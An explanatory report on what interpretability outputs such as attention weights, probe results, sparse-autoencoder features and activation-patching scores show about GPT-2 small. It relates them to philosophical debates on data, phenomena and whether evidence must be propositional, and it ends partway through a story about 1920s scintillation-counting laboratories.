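# What interpretability outputs are evidence of: attention maps, activation traces and patching results

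## What interpretability methods record

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. It is needed because engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a list of rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Much current work is called mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. Many of its practitioners hope that it will help them find dangerous behaviour that outside testing would miss.

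In this report, a record is whatever an interpretability method directly produces, such as a table of weights, a list of values or a measured change in the output. Records are numbers, or pictures drawn from numbers. Most of what researchers publish alongside them is interpretation, such as "this head looks for the name to repeat". Whether the numbers justify an interpretation is partly a question about neural networks and partly a question about evidence in general.

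### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The example throughout is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences of this type. Interpretability researchers have used such sentences as a test case ever since.

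A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. GPT-2 splits the running example sentence into fourteen tokens (thirteen words and a comma). Each token gets a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and the fourteen vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer makes two additions to every vector. One comes from an attention module, which brings in information from other positions. The other comes from a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

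The list of numbers at one layer and one position, for a given input, is an activation. Researchers call the succession of activations at one position the residual stream. Since each layer only adds to what is already there, the activation h at layer ℓ is a plain sum (leaving aside some rescaling):

h_ℓ = h_0 + attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ + MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and its average probability was 49%.

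### Attention weights from the last word

An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies the activation at every position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To settle how far position t draws on position s, the head takes the dot product of t's query with s's key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. A softmax over the positions then gives the attention weights. With the queries and keys stacked as the rows of two matrices Q and K, the whole table is

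A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and the entry in row t and column s is the attention weight from t to s. Each row sums to one. In GPT-2 a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so the weights on later ones are zero. The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. An attention map is the table A, or a picture of it.

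As an example with invented numbers, let d be 4 and let the query at the final "to" be (2, 1, 0, 1). If the key at "Mary" is (3, 0, 1, 0), the dot product is 6, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 3. Let each "John" score 1 and every other token 0. Exponentiating gives about 20.1 for "Mary", 2.7 for each "John" and 1 for each other token, which add up to about 36.5.

| Token | Score (invented) | Weight from the final "to" |
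|---|---|---|
| Mary | 3 | 0.550 |
| John, first occurrence | 1 | 0.074 |
| John, second occurrence | 1 | 0.074 |
| each of the other eleven | 0 | 0.027 |

This is one row from one head for one sentence, in a model with 144 heads. Researchers tend to describe such a row as "this head looks for the name to repeat", but the table supports almost none of that description. "Looks for" implies a task that the head performs on other inputs too. "The name to repeat" is only one description of "Mary", which is also the first name in the sentence, its second word, the only woman's name and the only name that occurs once. A single row cannot show which of these properties the head responds to. The weights also determine only how much each position counts in an average, not what the value vectors at those positions contain. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a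 model's output at all.

Researchers have captioned attention maps since the first transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need". In its appendix, Vaswani and colleagues printed pictures of attention weights and described two heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", that is, in working out what a pronoun refers to. The picture showed sharp weights from the word "its". Another caption has no such qualifier: "The heads clearly learned to perform different tasks."

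Wang and colleagues first used an intervention to show that three late heads directly raise the margin of the correct name. They then turned to the attention maps, where these heads put an average weight of 0.59 on that name. They hypothesised that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and wrote: "We therefore call these heads Name Mover Heads". After introducing this label, they report a test of the copying, in which they simulated each head attending to a single name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The label is therefore based on much more than an attention map, but a reader who sees it in a diagram can't tell that.

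### The activation at the last position

For the running sentence GPT-2 small produces 168 activations of 768 numbers each, counting one per layer and position, or about 129,000 numbers. Imagine a model with only six numbers per activation, and take the one at the final "to" in a late layer (the values are again invented):

h = (0.8, −1.3, 0.1, 2.4, −0.6, 0.0)

Nobody can read an activation trace directly. Claims that often accompany one, such as "by this layer the model represents Mary as the recipient", come from using another tool to interpret the activations, usually a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

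A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, while the model stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function g that maps f_l(x), the activation at layer l for input x, to a property z. Belinkov also points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. Linear probes date from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

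Suppose a linear probe, trained to tell whether the recipient is the first person named, has the invented weights (0.5, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying these with h entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.4 + 1.3 + 2.4 = 4.1, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.98. Researchers record this probability or, more often, the probe's accuracy over a test set. According to Belinkov, researchers have taken a high accuracy to show that the representation is of good quality, or that information in it is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Whether the model itself uses what the probe finds is a separate question, and early studies largely assumed that it does.

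A feature is a direction or subspace in activation space that someone proposes as a meaningful unit. In the toy case, the probe's weights point along such a direction, a candidate feature for "recipient named first". Researchers began using directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that "feature" sometimes refers to a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content.

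Definitions of a feature also differ in how much they assume. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace, and require additional empirical evidence to establish whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Calling a direction a feature in Barez and colleagues' sense is therefore already a causal claim.

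A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. An encoder converts the activation h into a much longer list z, a decoder D converts z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by the constant λ, and it pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature. Barez and colleagues note that the raw output for any given input is "just a small set of vectors" until a person or an automated system works out which concepts they correspond to.

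*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, shows what can happen at that last step. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John type and counted a success only when the model's next word was the right name, which it was in 79.7% of cases. A sparse autoencoder turned the 768 numbers at layer 8 into 24,576 features. Feature 17,491 had an average strength of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. A language model had earlier labelled it as a feature for cryptographic keys. In these sentences, it was active almost exclusively where the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small got 42 of those 45 sentences wrong, and only 19 of the other 255.

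The two researchers first proposed the obvious interpretation, that a feature for cryptographic keys becomes active on the wrong sort of key and interferes with the choice of name. They tested this by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activations. If the interpretation were right, accuracy on the keys sentences should have recovered, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they repeated the analysis with four other random samples of sentences, the trouble with "the keys" persisted, but other features ranked highest. The original numbers were correct, but "interferes" was the researchers' interpretation of them.

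### A change in score after patching

Patching means replacing an activation from one run of a model with an activation from another run and measuring how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a source sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on a second sentence, overwriting one activation with the saved one and letting the remaining layers compute as normal.

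For the running sentence, a suitable source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "John". The scores below are invented examples for a patch at the final "to" in a middle layer.

| Run | Score of "Mary" | Score of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sentence | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Source sentence | 11.6 | 15.0 | −3.4 |
| Running sentence with the patch | 13.2 | 12.6 | 0.6 |

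The patch lowers the score of "Mary" by 1.8 and its lead over "John" by 2.9. Researchers often report the change in the lead as a share of the gap in the lead between the two unpatched runs, which here is (0.6 − 3.5)/(−3.4 − 3.5), or 0.42. They tend to add a claim like "this is where the model stores who gets the drink".

With enough such measurements, researchers make broader claims. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that restricts the effect of a patch to chosen routes through the network. They assembled 26 heads into a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour, and claimed that it implements a three-step algorithm: identify the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The measurements behind this claim are changes in the difference between two scores.

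The 0.42 also depends on decisions that can't be recovered from the number, such as the choice of source sentence. The source sentence above keeps both names in place and changes only who does the giving, so the patch traces the recipient's name and position together. Using a source with "Alice" in place of "Mary" would trace the name alone. Using a source in which Alice does the giving would help show where the model registers the repetition, because no name would occur twice.

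Patching results also depend on the direction of copying. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies an activation from a sentence with a different answer into the running sentence. It tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep the answer "Mary". Denoising copies the other way and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can pick out different components. The unit of measurement also matters, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

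### The sentence and the record

Experts know the limits of each interpretability technique and allow for them, but the output does not show those limits. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, met this problem when they built a browser tool that lets people without training in the field run patching experiments. They write that "mechanistic results do not carry their own justification". In one example, patching an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into a sentence about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This result supports a claim about one layer and one position for one pair of prompts. A newcomer could easily conclude that the experiment has found where the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location, but it does not establish that the information is stored only there.

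"This head puts 0.55 of its weight from the last word on 'Mary'" restates part of the table, and anyone with the table can check it. "In sentences of this type, the head puts most of its weight on the name that occurs once" is an inference. Supporting it takes many more rows, and it could be false even if every number in the first table is correct. "This head looks for the name to repeat" is harder to classify. It may be the same inference in more vivid words, or it may add something, such as a purpose, that no number of rows would establish. The same is true of "the model represents Mary as the recipient" and "this is where the model stores who gets the drink". Readers have to ask whether each of these claims restates the record, is inferred from it or adds to it.

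## Data and phenomena in a neural network

Scientists in every field use records to draw conclusions about things the records do not directly show. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) is the source of the usual philosophical vocabulary for this step. In the paper, data are the records that measurements and experiments produce, such as bubble-chamber photographs or the error rates of people in a memory test. Phenomena are stable features of the world that scientists use data to detect, such as the decay of the proton. Theories are the general accounts that explain phenomena. Bogen and Woodward argue that theories typically do not predict or explain data, which are what people observe. They were opposing a view with roots in logical positivism, on which theories predict and explain what people observe.

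### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward take their main example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had offered "lead melts at 327 degrees C" as a law about observable things. They reply that nobody observes lead melting at that temperature. To measure the melting point, an experimenter puts powdered lead in a very thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at quite the same temperature as the lead, and nobody can tell exactly when melting starts. Repeated readings of one sample with the same sensor therefore differ slightly, even when the equipment works properly.

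Suppose that five readings come out at 327.1, 327.9, 326.8, 328.0 and 327.7 °C (the values are invented). Each reading xᵢ is the true melting point μ plus an error eᵢ:

xᵢ = μ + eᵢ

According to Bogen and Woodward, the mean is a good estimate of μ if the small causes of error act independently, have roughly equal effects, push the reading up as often as down, and add together. The mean of the five readings is 327.5, and its standard error (the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number) is 0.52/√5, or about 0.23. Bogen and Woodward write the result as 327.5 ± 0.1, which would require 28 readings with the same scatter.

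The number 327.5 is a property of the five readings as a set, and none of them equals it. That number would match the true melting point exactly only by luck.

### Why theories explain phenomena

A theory of how lead atoms bond can explain why lead melts near 327.5 °C, but not why a particular reading was 326.8 °C, since that also depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and the attention of the person reading it. Bogen and Woodward call data "idiosyncratic" to the experiments that produce them. Phenomena occur in many settings, and different procedures can detect them.

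They do not deny that the melting point is one of the causes of each reading, or that people can reasonably mention it when asked to explain one. Their claim is about what they call systematic explanation, which has to show in detail how a result depends on the factors cited, and should also connect different facts through a few common mechanisms. Maxwell and Boltzmann, for example, explained the gas law by deriving it from assumptions about how molecules move and interact, rather than just saying that molecules cause gases to behave as they do. Even if someone could put together a comparable account of the 326.8 reading, it would apply to little else.

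Bogen and Woodward argue that scientists can trust data without being able to explain how the data arose. Their example is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973. Physicists at CERN took about 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs, of which roughly 100 seemed to show a neutrino striking a particle and leaving again as a neutrino. A stray neutron could produce the same picture, and the physicists could not work out from theory how many stray neutrons to expect. They used several rough simulations to set an upper limit. They also noticed that the candidate events occurred throughout the chamber, whereas neutrons should have collided mostly near its walls. These checks made the photographs good evidence, although they did not explain any individual photograph.

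A second laboratory found the same currents with electronic detectors, whose records look nothing like photographs. Bogen and Woodward expect a real phenomenon to be detectable in such different ways. They suspect an artefact if only one very specialised body of data reveals an effect, or if the effect's character changes greatly with the details of the procedure.

### Objections to the distinction

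*The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* (Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, 2025) divides critics of the distinction between data and phenomena into those who reject it, those who would draw it elsewhere, and those who accept it but deny what Bogen and Woodward conclude from it. The paper takes the third position.

Bruce Glymour argued in *Data and phenomena* (2000) that the distinction is unnecessary. Statisticians already distinguish a sample from the population it comes from. If phenomena are patterns in the population, Bogen and Woodward have only given those patterns a new name. If phenomena are something else, scientists can still infer from samples to populations without mentioning them.

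Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion*, replies that a phenomenon can be the cause of a pattern. The astronomers Mayor and Queloz found that the speed of the star 51 Pegasi towards and away from the Earth rises and falls periodically. This periodic curve is a pattern in data, but the discovery that mattered to astronomers was the planet whose gravity produces it. A pulsating star could have produced the same curve, and other methods could have revealed the planet through different data. Apel concedes that this answers Glymour only if Bogen and Woodward were describing how scientists use the word "phenomenon", rather than introducing their own technical term. Whether or not the planet is called a phenomenon, astronomers need evidence beyond the curve to infer that it exists.

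McAllister (1997) raises a related objection in *Phenomena and patterns in data sets*. Any data set contains infinitely many patterns, and McAllister holds that all of them have an equal claim to be phenomena, so each investigator stipulates which ones count. This objection has little force against the planet, since nobody stipulated it, but it is harder to dismiss when the supposed phenomenon is itself a pattern.

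Leonelli (2009), in *On the Locality of Data and Claims about Phenomena*, objects that data are not tied to the experiments that produced them. Biologists who study organisms such as mice or yeast share their results through databases. Curators label each dataset with the phenomena it might bear on and describe how and by whom it was made. Other researchers can then use it to support claims that its makers never considered. Claims about phenomena can also be local. For example, researchers who study bacteria use "cell wall" for a different structure than those who study fungi. Leonelli thinks the real difference is that claims about phenomena are propositions and data are not, which raises the separate question of whether evidence must take the form of sentences.

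Leonelli's argument shows that data can be relevant beyond the context in which they were produced. But it undermines the original position less than it may seem to, because Leonelli also says that researchers have to look at how a dataset was produced to judge whether it is reliable.

As Norelli and colleagues summarize his view, Schindler accepts the distinction but argues that nobody can infer an unobservable phenomenon from data without theory. The 1988 examples partly support this. The estimate of lead's melting point relies on assumptions about errors, and the physicists at CERN relied on theory when they expected neutrons near the walls. But Bogen and Woodward's view requires only that these assumptions can come from somewhere other than the theory that explains the phenomenon. This is clearly true for lead, whose melting point people can measure without any theory of atomic bonds.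 It is less clear for CERN, where the physicists were looking for neutral currents largely because a new theory predicted them.

Woodward (2011), in a paper also called *Data and phenomena*, restated the distinction and defended it against several critics. The paper defines data as "public records produced by measurement and experiment" that serve as evidence for phenomena, a definition Norelli and colleagues quote. This definition allows data to move between research settings, does not require them to be free of theory, and does not mention error.

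Norelli and colleagues challenge a different part of the position, the claim that scientists do not infer theories from data or predict data from theories. They describe an image-recognition network trained on labelled lung scans to estimate whether a nodule is malignant. Doctors had treated size as the main sign, but the network still discriminated well when the malignant and benign nodules were matched for size, so it was detecting something else as well. They also discuss causal Bayesian networks, which combine a diagram of causes and effects with the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of all its direct causes. Algorithms build these networks from data, and one such study divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms. In both cases, they argue, researchers go directly from data to a model and back again, and the model serves as a theory.

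The first half of this is convincing, but the second is less so. The lung network takes a scan, which is the datum here, and returns a probability of cancer. It does not predict the scan, and Norelli and colleagues call its outputs "simulated" data. One could also dispute that such a network is a theory of anything. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue that people build machine-learning models mostly without regard to theory in the field where they apply them. The causal networks are a better example, but they predict how data will be distributed, whereas Bogen and Woodward's argument was chiefly about individual items of data.

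### A head that copies names

In interpretability, the trained network is the object of study, so it corresponds to the lead in Bogen and Woodward's melting-point example, not to the theory. The row of attention weights with 0.550 on "Mary" is a datum, while "This head copies names" is a claim about a phenomenon because it covers prompts that nobody has run. A claim about one part of one model can still describe a phenomenon, since Bogen and Woodward include particular objects, processes and states, and Apel's example is a planet orbiting a single star.

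| | Lead | A name-copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Datum | One thermometer reading | The head's weights on one prompt |
| Pattern | Mean of the readings | Average weight on the correct name |
| Phenomenon | Lead melts at about 327.5 °C | The head copies the name it attends to |
| Theory | How lead atoms bond | Why training produces heads that copy |

The parallel is imperfect in the third row. The mean of the readings estimates the melting point, and more readings improve the estimate. But the average attention weight does not estimate copying, however much data is collected, because the weights leave out what the value vectors contain. A head could put most of its weight on the right name in every sentence and pass on nothing that identifies the name.

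Copying is also unlike the planet, which causes the curve. A head's copying doesn't cause its attention weights and takes place through a different set of matrices, so it needs its own evidence, which Wang and colleagues obtained from a separate copying test. The two laboratories that detected neutral currents detected the same thing, whereas the attention weights show which name the head draws on and the copying test shows what it does with a name. Both findings have to hold for the claim to be true.

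The nearest thing to a theory here is the researchers' account of the network, such as the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed. That account predicts records, as Norelli and colleagues would expect. It implies that the name that occurs only once will get the higher score, which anyone can check prompt by prompt, but not that a particular weight will be 0.550 rather than 0.530. Bogen and Woodward's description therefore still fits the account for individual values.

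### Records without measurement error

Comparing a network to a lump of lead is difficult because an experimenter can record the network's activations exactly. Given the model's parameters θ and an input x, the activation at layer ℓ is a function h_ℓ(x; θ), with no error term like the one in the thermometer equation. A second run gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, and anyone who has the model and the input can derive every entry in the record.

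Bogen and Woodward thought it was usually impossible to trace how the factors behind a datum combined to produce it, because those factors are often too numerous and too hard to get at. The factors behind an activation are also numerous, since GPT-2 small has over a hundred million parameters, but all of them can be inspected, so this part of their argument does not apply to neural networks.

However, deriving a number is only part of explaining it systematically. An experimenter can change a word, run the model again and see how an attention weight depends on the input. This does not meet the second requirement, which was to connect that weight with others through a few common mechanisms. The same hundred million parameters would produce any other entry in the table just as well. Norelli and colleagues mention a similar situation in atmospheric science, where physicists can calculate the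 spectrum that a given mixture of gases would produce, but different mixtures can produce nearly the same spectrum, so an observed spectrum can still have several explanations.

Bogen and Woodward called data idiosyncratic partly because of error, but also because data depend on the design of the experiment and the procedure for collecting them. This dependence is just as strong in a network. Let w(x) be the weight a head puts on the correct name in prompt x. Every value of w(x) is exact, but the values differ between prompts, so the average depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on sentences of the Mary-and-John type and 0.10 on newspaper text. Its average is 0.35 on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 0.55 on one with nine Mary-and-John sentences for every newspaper sentence.

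None of these averages is more accurate than the others. Thermometer readings of lead's melting point scatter around a value that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and a better thermometer reduces the scatter. There is no such value underlying w(x), so a better instrument would not bring its values closer together. A standard error calculated over prompts indicates how well the sample represents the kind of prompt the researcher chose to sample, but gives no information about other kinds.

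McAllister's objection is therefore stronger here than it was for planets, because whoever chooses the prompts also chooses which average to report. But once that choice is public, the average is a fact that others can check, and the choice has no effect on whether the head still copies names in newspaper text.

The choice of layer and of metric has the same effect. Patching one layer later, or measuring in probabilities instead of logits, gives a different exact number. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, the failure on "the keys" persisted when the sample changed. The ranking of sparse features changed, and measurement error was not the cause. By Bogen and Woodward's test, the failure is plausibly a phenomenon, at least for sentences of that type, and the first ranking looks like an artefact of the sample.

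Exact access makes it much easier for interpretability researchers to rule out other causes. They can change one word or one activation in a network and hold everything else fixed. The physicists at CERN, by contrast, could not remove the stray neutrons, and a team measuring neutrinos from the sun had to bury its tank a mile underground to keep out other radiation. Checking the method is also easy. In the 1920s, physicists in Cambridge found that observers in Vienna, who were counting the flashes that protons supposedly made on a screen, went on reporting flashes when the source was fully shielded. This showed that something was wrong with the counts, even without a theory of human vision to explain it. The corresponding check in interpretability is a random control, in which researchers run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

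An attention weight or a patching score is therefore also of little use when shared without details of how it was produced. The curators Leonelli describes attach a description of the experiment to each dataset so that researchers who weren't involved can judge it. For a patching result, the description would have to include the prompts, the source sentence, the layer and the metric.

### Sparse features as processed data

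Attention weights and activations come directly from the model's computation, while the features that a sparse autoencoder reports come from a second trained network that converts the activations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised 2026) reports that philosophers have largely given up hope of a pure observational basis. This is a reason to doubt that the activations are the real data and the features only an interpretation of them.

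Bokulich's *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data* lists seven ways in which scientists use models to produce data: conversion, correction, interpolation, scaling, fusion, assimilation and synthetic data. Conversion is probably the most common. A mercury thermometer gives the height of a column, which people convert into a temperature using the rate at which mercury expands. Geologists find the depth of an oil reservoir by measuring how long a sound takes to travel down and back. If the time is t and the speed of sound in the rock is v, the depth is vt/2. An echo that takes 2 seconds implies a depth of 3 kilometres if the speed is 3 kilometres per second, but 2.5 kilometres if it is 2.5 kilometres per second. Since the speed varies between kinds of rock, geologists first build a model of the layers underground, partly from boreholes. Uncertainty in that model carries over to the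 depths they calculate, but these are still more reliable than depths obtained without a model. Bokulich concludes that processed data are typically better than raw data.

A sparse autoencoder also performs a conversion, which relies on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, much as the geologists' conversion relies on a model of the rock. Someone who trains another autoencoder with a different penalty λ or a different number of features can get different feature strengths from the same activation. Anyone with the same two networks will reproduce the feature strength of 10.28 in the study of "the keys", but that value still depends on choices that have nothing to do with GPT-2.

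It is doubtful that Bokulich's favourable verdict extends to sparse features. Drilling can reveal a reservoir's depth, and Bokulich cites a study of magnetic-field maps in which boreholes confirmed that a model had filled the gaps between measurements well. The usual check on a sparse autoencoder is whether its features add up to something close to the original activation. Passing this check shows that little has been lost, but many different sets of directions could pass it, and no one has an independent list of the model's true features to compare them with. Interventions come closest to the independent check that drilling provides, and the one that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried went against their first interpretation.

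The same feature can also be a datum for one person and a phenomenon for another. Leonelli, in *What Counts as Scientific Data*, argues that results become data only when researchers take them as evidence for a claim. For the person who trains an autoencoder, "the model has a feature for cryptographic keys" is a conclusion about a phenomenon, and the text that activates the feature is the evidence. A second researcher who downloads the labelled features treats that conclusion as part of the data. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, describes a similar problem in research on microbes. Philosophers often recommend judging processed data by whether they suit their purpose, and Wallis argues that this standard can fail when the people who produce the data are not the people who use them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi adopted the label "cryptographic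 keys" from other researchers, and it did not fit the keys in their sentences.

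## Does evidence have to be stated in sentences?

Attention maps and lists of activations are neither true nor false, whereas a claim such as "this head copies names" must be one or the other. According to an influential view in the philosophy of science, a map therefore cannot support the claim until someone puts the map into words. On that view, researchers have no evidence until they describe what they recorded.

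### The inferential view

The argument is short:

1. Evidence supports a hypothesis only by standing in an inferential relation to it, for example by entailing it or making it more probable.
2. Only sentences, and things that resemble sentences in being true or false, stand in inferential relations.
3. So a record supports no hypothesis until someone restates it in sentences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reasoning to papers that Carl Hempel and Moritz Schlick published in 1935. Both were logical empiricists, who hoped to explain the authority of science through logic and observation. They treated a theory as a system of sentences. To test a theory, a scientist uses its laws and a description of the starting conditions to derive a sentence about what an observer should find, then compares it with a sentence reporting what an observer found.

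The logical empiricists thought only sentences could be evidence, partly because a sentence can contradict a claim. The statement that a street was wet at noon contradicts the claim that it stayed dry all day, which a photograph of the wet street cannot do. They also wanted evidence that anyone could check. Some philosophers had taken observation reports to describe private experiences, such as how a litmus solution looks to the person holding it. Hempel proposed that the reports describe public facts instead, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial. This mattered politically too, because the logical empiricists used the public character of evidence to argue against the Nazi doctrine that Jews and "Aryans" think so differently that German students should not learn Einstein's physics.

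The simplest account of the inferential relation is that a theory gains support when a prediction it entails comes true. This account has two well-known difficulties. First, laws rarely entail anything observable without auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the thermometer works. Second, a theory that entails a true prediction still entails it after someone adds an irrelevant claim. "This head copies names" and "this head copies names and the Moon is hollow" entail the same predictions for every prompt, so the account counts a correct prediction as support for both, even though a model's response to a prompt is not evidence about the Moon.

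### Propositions in probability and epistemology

Many later philosophers replaced deduction with probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. E must therefore be something that can have a probability. The statement "The thermometer reads 38 °C" can have one, but a thermometer or a photograph of one can't. This is why Bayesians work with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a description of the evidence".

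In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson similarly concludes that evidence consists of propositions, as part of an argument that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. He reasons from how people use evidence. They look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and what a hypothesis explains is *that* something is so, for example that the street is wet. They also ask how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and they reject hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. Only propositions can have probabilities in this sense or be inconsistent with one another.

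A proposition is what a sentence states, and sentences in different languages can state the same one. Williamson's conclusion therefore doesn't require anyone to write a sentence down. A researcher who looks at an attention map and sees that "Mary" has the largest weight already knows a proposition, and so has evidence. A visitor who looks at the same coloured squares without knowing what they stand for doesn't have that evidence.

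The propositional sense of "evidence" is narrower than the everyday one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) points out that lawyers, judges, historians and journalists all speak of evidence, and that in a courtroom it may be a knife. Someone who takes evidence to be propositional can accept this usage and add that the knife proves nothing by itself. The evidence against the defendant is the fact that the knife was in the defendant's car with the victim's blood on it.

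### Causes and error rates

Bogen and Woodward (1993), in *Evading the IRS*, rejected the inferential view altogether. "IRS" stands for "inferential relations among sentences". They argue that how data bear on a theory depends on causal connections and on the error characteristics of the process scientists use to produce the data and detect phenomena from them. One error characteristic is how often a test comes out positive when there is nothing to find. They think that neither the causal connections nor the error characteristics depend on formal relations between sentences, and that studying those relations does little to clarify them.

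Votsis (2011), in *Data meet theory*, divides their case into two objections. The first is that confirmation does not require inferential relations, since many data are not sentences and cannot be turned into them. The second is that inferential relations are not enough for confirmation, since they leave out facts about instruments and detection processes that affect the data's value as evidence.

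Scientific practice gives both objections some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often draw, photograph or tabulate their results, and that disputes over such records tend to be about causes rather than the meanings of words. Anatomists may disagree about whether a dark spot in a micrograph comes from a real structure or from the stain. Physicists may wonder whether a blip in a Geiger counter record came from their sample or from a surge in background radiation.

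Bogen and Woodward also say that their approach gives insight into Hempel's raven paradox. Suppose that every black raven supports "all ravens are black". That sentence is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", which every white shoe supports by the same rule. If equivalent sentences have the same evidence, white shoes support the claim that all ravens are black. Much of the oddity disappears when one considers how someone found the shoe. A search for ravens in a forest could have shown the claim to be false, but a search of a shoe cupboard could not, because it would turn up no white ravens even if the world were full of them. The sentence "this thing is white and is not a raven" omits how the thing was found.

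### Votsis's reply

Votsis finds neither objection compelling. A defender of the inferential view can deal with data that are not sentences by describing them in sentences. A digital photograph is already a list of numbers, and each number corresponds to a sentence such as "the pixel in row 40, column 12 has brightness 203". The full description would be tedious, but it would include everything the camera stored. A drawing or a photographic plate is harder to describe this way because it is not divided into units, but a fine enough grid would capture whatever a scientist could measure on it.

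Adding premises answers the complaint about instruments. In *Making Contact with Observations*, Votsis (2007) had already accused Bogen and Woodward of forgetting a principle associated with the physicist Pierre Duhem, that nobody can test a theory in isolation. Votsis argues that theories do entail and predict data when combined with suitable auxiliary hypotheses. One of the paper's four cases is the discovery of Neptune. Newton's theory of gravity does not by itself imply a point of light in any particular part of the sky. Astronomers combined it with the irregular orbit of Uranus and the assumption that an unknown planet was responsible, and calculated where to point a telescope.

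The reliability of an instrument can enter an argument in the same way:

- The thermometer reads 38.0 °C.
- Readings from thermometers of this type, properly used, are within 0.2 °C of the patient's temperature 95% of the time.
- The nurse used it properly.
- So the patient's temperature is probably between 37.8 and 38.2 °C.

Everything here is stated in a sentence, including the error rate that Bogen and Woodward care about. Woodward's 1989 paper *Data and phenomena* also gives Votsis some support. It describes the procedures of interest as "inferring claims about phenomena from claims about data", and a claim about data is a sentence.

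Votsis's reply makes it plausible that any scientific use of data can be reconstructed as an argument, but this does not show that the reconstruction explains why the evidence is strong. "The nurse used it properly" improves the argument only if it is true, and that depends on what happened at the bedside. Bogen and Woodward could accept the reconstruction and still maintain that the facts it reports are what make the evidence strong.

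### Chadwick in Pettersson's laboratory

The Vienna observers who kept reporting flashes from a shielded source worked for Hans Pettersson. In the 1920s, his laboratory and Ernest Rutherford's in Cambridge ran similar experiments to find out which elements disintegrate and emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers in both laboratories watched a screen for the faint flashes of particles striking it. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and several other elements, but Rutherford's did not.

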